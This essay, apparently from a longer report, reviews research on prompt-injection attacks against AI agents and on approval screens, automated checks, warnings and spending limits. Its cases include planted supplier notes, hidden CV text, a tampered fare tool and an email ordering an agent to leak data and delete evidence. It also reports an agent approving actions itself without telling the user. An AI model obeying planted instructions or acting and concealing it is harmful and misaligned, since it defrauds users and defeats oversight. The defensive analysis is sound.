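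Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the contents of a permission request matter. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv and ask permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, so the user can't tell from the request that the file contains more than the totals.

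Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, on one of four kinds of screen.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The same, with the exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
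| The same facts, arranged to show what the action would do | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information helped, but even with the best screen people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. The improvement from the log to the rearranged facts could be due to chance. Participants also did nothing but review requests, half of which were unsafe, so they were probably more alert than someone whose agent is attacked once a year.

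For the invoice case, the most useful addition would be a line showing where the account number came from. A user who learns that the agent found it on an unfamiliar website has a reason to call the supplier.

### How often people approve

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most of the commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they do object when they have something they can judge.

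In a more direct test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and partway through swapped one request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, though people who click through quickly also reach more requests, which may explain part of the drop. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for an automated replacement. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands meant to look dangerous.

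Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. For example, a user who has approved thirty payments in a row may just be tired of the requests, and may not want the agent to start making payments without asking.

People outside the software industry also approve much of what an agent proposes. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 such people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The study had no attacker, but seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action let through 40% of the unrequested ones.

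Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions. Setting rules may have made them feel protected, but Yan recruited some of this group later and did not assign them at random. People probably wanted some of the actions they approved, since a traveller may like the idea of a lounge pass. Nobody would want to pay a thief, so these rates may overstate how often people would miss such a payment.

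### The case for asking anyway

Companies have good reasons to ask users for approval. In Hossain and colleagues' study, even the barest screen led people to refuse 45% of the unsafe requests, all of which would have gone through unchecked. Asking also respects users' authority over their own money. In Yan's study, 31 of the 35 people who set rules wanted the agent to ask before spending, and users can't know when they write a rule whether they will want a particular purchase.

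Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that the default of asking the user before every file change and command is safe, but that it prevents users from starting a large task and walking away. Some users want both the safety and the freedom to walk away. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets an automated check approve all his own coding work but goes back to reviewing actions himself when they affect other teams.

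The AI Now Institute doesn't think human approval is enough when people are hurried or tired of being asked. It also advises against using agents that read untrusted material and can run code or access sensitive systems, because their models can't tell data from instructions.

Users may also have less control than the settings suggest. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Claude, when set to "Needs approval", sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating an email draft, without telling the user. ChatGPT's agent mode, which worked in a remote browser, gave users no way to approve or deny actions. These products change quickly, but a setting that overstates the user's control can affect who gets blamed. If an agent pays a thief under a setting called "Needs approval", other people will naturally assume that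 the user approved the payment.

### A choice that isn't one

The user could refuse to pay account 40718832, but because they can't tell good account numbers from bad ones, the only safe policy would be to refuse every payment to a new supplier. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) call such options pseudo-choices in *Don't blame me*. They had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each emergency had six possible actions, and an AI system let people choose from all six, four, two or only one. People could also reject all the actions, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

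People with a single option felt less responsible for the crash than people with two or more, but they did not hold the developer more responsible. Faas and colleagues did not ask onlookers to judge the overseers, and onlookers may be less forgiving than the overseers were of themselves. An approval screen that nobody could judge may therefore turn the user into a moral crumple zone, taking more of the blame without being better protected.

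### Letting software do the checking

In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for most individual and team subscribers to Claude Code, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and it stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, most of which the paid testers had approved. In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models using the check. Only 0.09% had succeeded without it, so the models resisted nearly all attacks without its help. OpenAI's similar check made more difference, reducing the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

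Hossain and colleagues tested an automatic block on two small language models. Without it, the agents carried out unauthorised actions in 52 and 58 of 120 attacks. The block reduced this to 6 and 7, but each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks.

These results may not carry over fully to the invoice case. In the design Anthropic described, the check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the web pages the agent has read, so planted text can't influence it directly. But the check also has no record of where the agent found an account number, which puts it in much the same position as the user. It might block the payment because the user never named that account, but then it would have to block legitimate payments to new suppliers too. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

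An automated check is the design that prevents more harm, and it probably also moves blame towards the company, which runs the check and is best able to improve it. If the check lets a theft through, the user hasn't approved anything, and people usually put little blame on someone who had no chance to intervene.

### Which warnings people notice

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested whether warnings help people notice that an attacker has turned their agent against them. They recruited 303 people online, nearly nine in ten of whom had a university degree. Each person used an AI agent for three of nine realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, answering email or booking a ride, without knowing that the researchers had compromised the agent in every task. In one task, hidden text in one CV exaggerated the candidate's qualifications. In another, a tampered travel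 tool added $10 to a competitor's fare. In a third, a malicious email told the agent to send personal information to a stranger and delete the evidence.

Each participant got one of three warnings: a disclaimer at the start, a small reminder beside every answer, or an alert that interrupted the task when the agent produced something suspicious. After each task, participants said whether they had noticed anything unusual, and "unsure" counted as noticing.

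Overall, 14.1% of people noticed something wrong. The share was 8.6% with the disclaimer, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. Fewer could say what was wrong, at 2.7% with the disclaimer and 17.2% with the alert.

The exact figures are uncertain. The paper's text describes three groups of about 100 people, but its tables list 183, 60 and 60, and only the sizes in the tables fit the overall rate. With those sizes, the gap between the reminder and the alert could easily be due to chance. Another table lists 85 people, or 28%, as having noticed an attack, perhaps because it includes anyone who noticed one in any of their three tasks. Every task contained an attack, so the results can't show how often an alert would make people suspect an agent that wasn't under attack. They also can't show whether the disclaimer helped, because everyone got some kind of warning.

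The alert helped most when people could easily check the result. With cover letters, where the planted text caused an odd spelling, the share of people who noticed rose from 6.3% with the disclaimer to 40% with the alert. With web searches, it rose from 9.8% to 50%. Travel bookings and email took more work to check, and the share rose only from 7.9% and 9.3%, respectively, to 15%. In the invoice case, a warning would be easy to check if it showed the new account number beside the one on the supplier's last invoice. A warning that only said "verify the recipient" would leave the user to find the old number and compare the two.

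Warnings can also make people trust an agent more. Participants who missed the attack often reported more trust afterwards, especially if they had seen the reminder or the alert. One said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". This is dangerous because software can only alert users to what it has detected, and users accustomed to alerts may take their absence as a sign that a payment is safe.

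A precise warning gives the user a real chance to prevent the theft, and it also increases the blame for ignoring it, as it probably would have for Bob, who left two-factor authentication off. That seems fair if the warning was clear and rare. A general disclaimer gives the user much less to act on, and only 24% of the people who got the one in Li and colleagues' study even noticed it. Its main effect may be to let the company reply that it had warned everyone. The experiments on driving suggest that this works only in part, since people still blamed a car company that had told its driver to watch the road. (Its value in court is a separate question.)

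### Limits, delays and records

A spending limit works even if nobody notices the attack. A cap of $500 per payment would have stopped the $2,000 transfer. A thief could still ask for $499, or for several payments, so a good cap also limits the total per day or week. A list of approved recipients is stricter. If the agent could pay only accounts that the user had entered, the planted text would have had no effect, but the user would have had to get the supplier's details and enter them once.

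The case for such limits is based more on how they work than on experiments. The closest evidence is Hossain and colleagues' automatic block, which also enforced the user's restrictions outside the language model. The default setting will probably matter, because people in Yan's study rarely chose firm rules when they could choose "ask" instead.

Delayed or reversible payments help only if someone discovers the theft in time. In the invoice case, the supplier complains after a week, so a one-day delay would not have helped unless something had prompted the user to check the payment. Holding only the first payment to a new account while asking the supplier to confirm the account details would be more useful. Salerno and colleagues recommend that agents make clear whether the user can undo an action. Users would then at least know which requests deserve their attention.

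These measures would probably affect blame too. A user who keeps a low cap looks careful, while one who removes it looks more like Bob. A deployer that offers no cap looks careless.

An activity record can prevent harm if people see it before they approve an action. After a theft, it can only help to stop the next one and establish who did what. Jason Weitzman's bank treated a receipt as proof that he had authorised the charges, but a good record would show whether he, the agent or an automated check had approved each one. The agent shouldn't write this record, because an attacker who controls the agent could also control what it records. Hossain and colleagues used a separate recorder for this reason.

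### Describing the agent as independent

Calling an agent "autonomous" may lead users to check it less and could change whom they blame, even though the label doesn't change what the agent can do. In Carro and Lagnado's stories, whichever party chose on its own to hack got more of the blame, and Meier and colleagues found that people who blamed one party more tended to blame the other less. A deployer that advertises its agent's independence may therefore shift blame from the user to the agent.

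Humanising an AI may not also protect its deployer from blame. Wasserziehr argues in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes* that it makes it easier for an AI's makers to dodge responsibility. But when Joo's participants read about an AI with hobbies and a dog, they blamed the AI more and the company no less. Descriptions may also have little effect, since Lima and colleagues tried to vary how autonomous an AI seemed and failed.

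### After the money is gone

A refund after a theft covers the user's loss and, if just-world theory is right, makes other people less inclined to blame the user. It also gives the deployer a financial reason to prevent future thefts. Some users might become less careful if they expected to get their money back, though they would still have an unpaid supplier and a week of trouble.

An explanation probably won't change blame much, since simple explanations had no effect in Lima and colleagues' experiments. But it can still prevent harm, because if the deployer finds the planted text and names the page, other companies can block that page.

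For that to happen, someone has to report the theft. A user who expects blame might say nothing, like the Binance employees Ori Segal had in mind, and the page would stay online, where it could trick others. Tech Policy Press' *How shifting responsibility for AI harms undermines democratic accountability* argues more broadly that a focus on individual responsibility obscures systemic failures. Both arguments are plausible, but neither includes a test of whether blame reduces learning.

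Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, look at the matter from the other side and ask what an institution can learn when people blame the AI. They agree that an AI system can't be morally responsible, but they think that dismissing such blame as scapegoating wastes information. They distinguish three kinds of complaint, which are easy to imagine in the invoice case:

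- "I have no idea why it paid them" expresses ignorance, and suggests that the company should explain the system better.
- "It never asked me" expresses diminished control, and suggests giving the user a real say.
- "It should never send money to a stranger" is condemnation, and suggests that the product has crossed a line people care about.

This is a sensible way to sort customers' complaints, but Killoran and Park's article is an opinion piece and doesn't test whether companies that sort them this way prevent more harm. Complaints may also suggest the wrong remedy. The user who says "it never asked me" would probably have approved the payment if it had. And customers who blame the agent may not know about the attacker, so the company still has to investigate. There seems to be no published reply to the article. Wasserziehr's view differs from theirs mainly in emphasis. He worries that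 companies will use blame of the AI to avoid responsibility, while Killoran and Park hope to use that blame to find the people responsible.

### Choosing between the measures

The table separates what researchers have measured about harm from what one can only infer about blame.

| Measure | Evidence that it reduces harm | Probable effect on blame |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check that blocks risky actions | Good in tests, less certain for a plausible account number | Moves towards the company |
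| Approval request that shows sources and consequences | Moderate, from simulated decisions | Moves towards the user, fairly if the problem was visible |
| Bare approval request | Some, but weak when people are tired or can't judge it | Moves towards the user |
| Specific warning that is easy to check | Moderate for noticing attacks, none for money saved | Moves strongly towards a user who ignores it |
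| General disclaimer | Little sign of any benefit | Moves slightly towards the user |
| Spending caps, approved recipients, delays | Follows from how they work, with little direct testing | Moves towards a company that left them out |
| Activity record | Moderate if people see it before approving | Depends on what it shows |
| Describing the agent as independent | None | Moves towards the agent, perhaps not away from the company |
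| Refunds | None for preventing theft, though they repair the loss | Moves away from the user |

If a deployer could make only one change to the agent in the invoice case, it should probably restrict payments to new accounts. A confirmation box would be cheaper and look responsible, but the thief would probably still get the $2,000 unless the box told the user something about the account.
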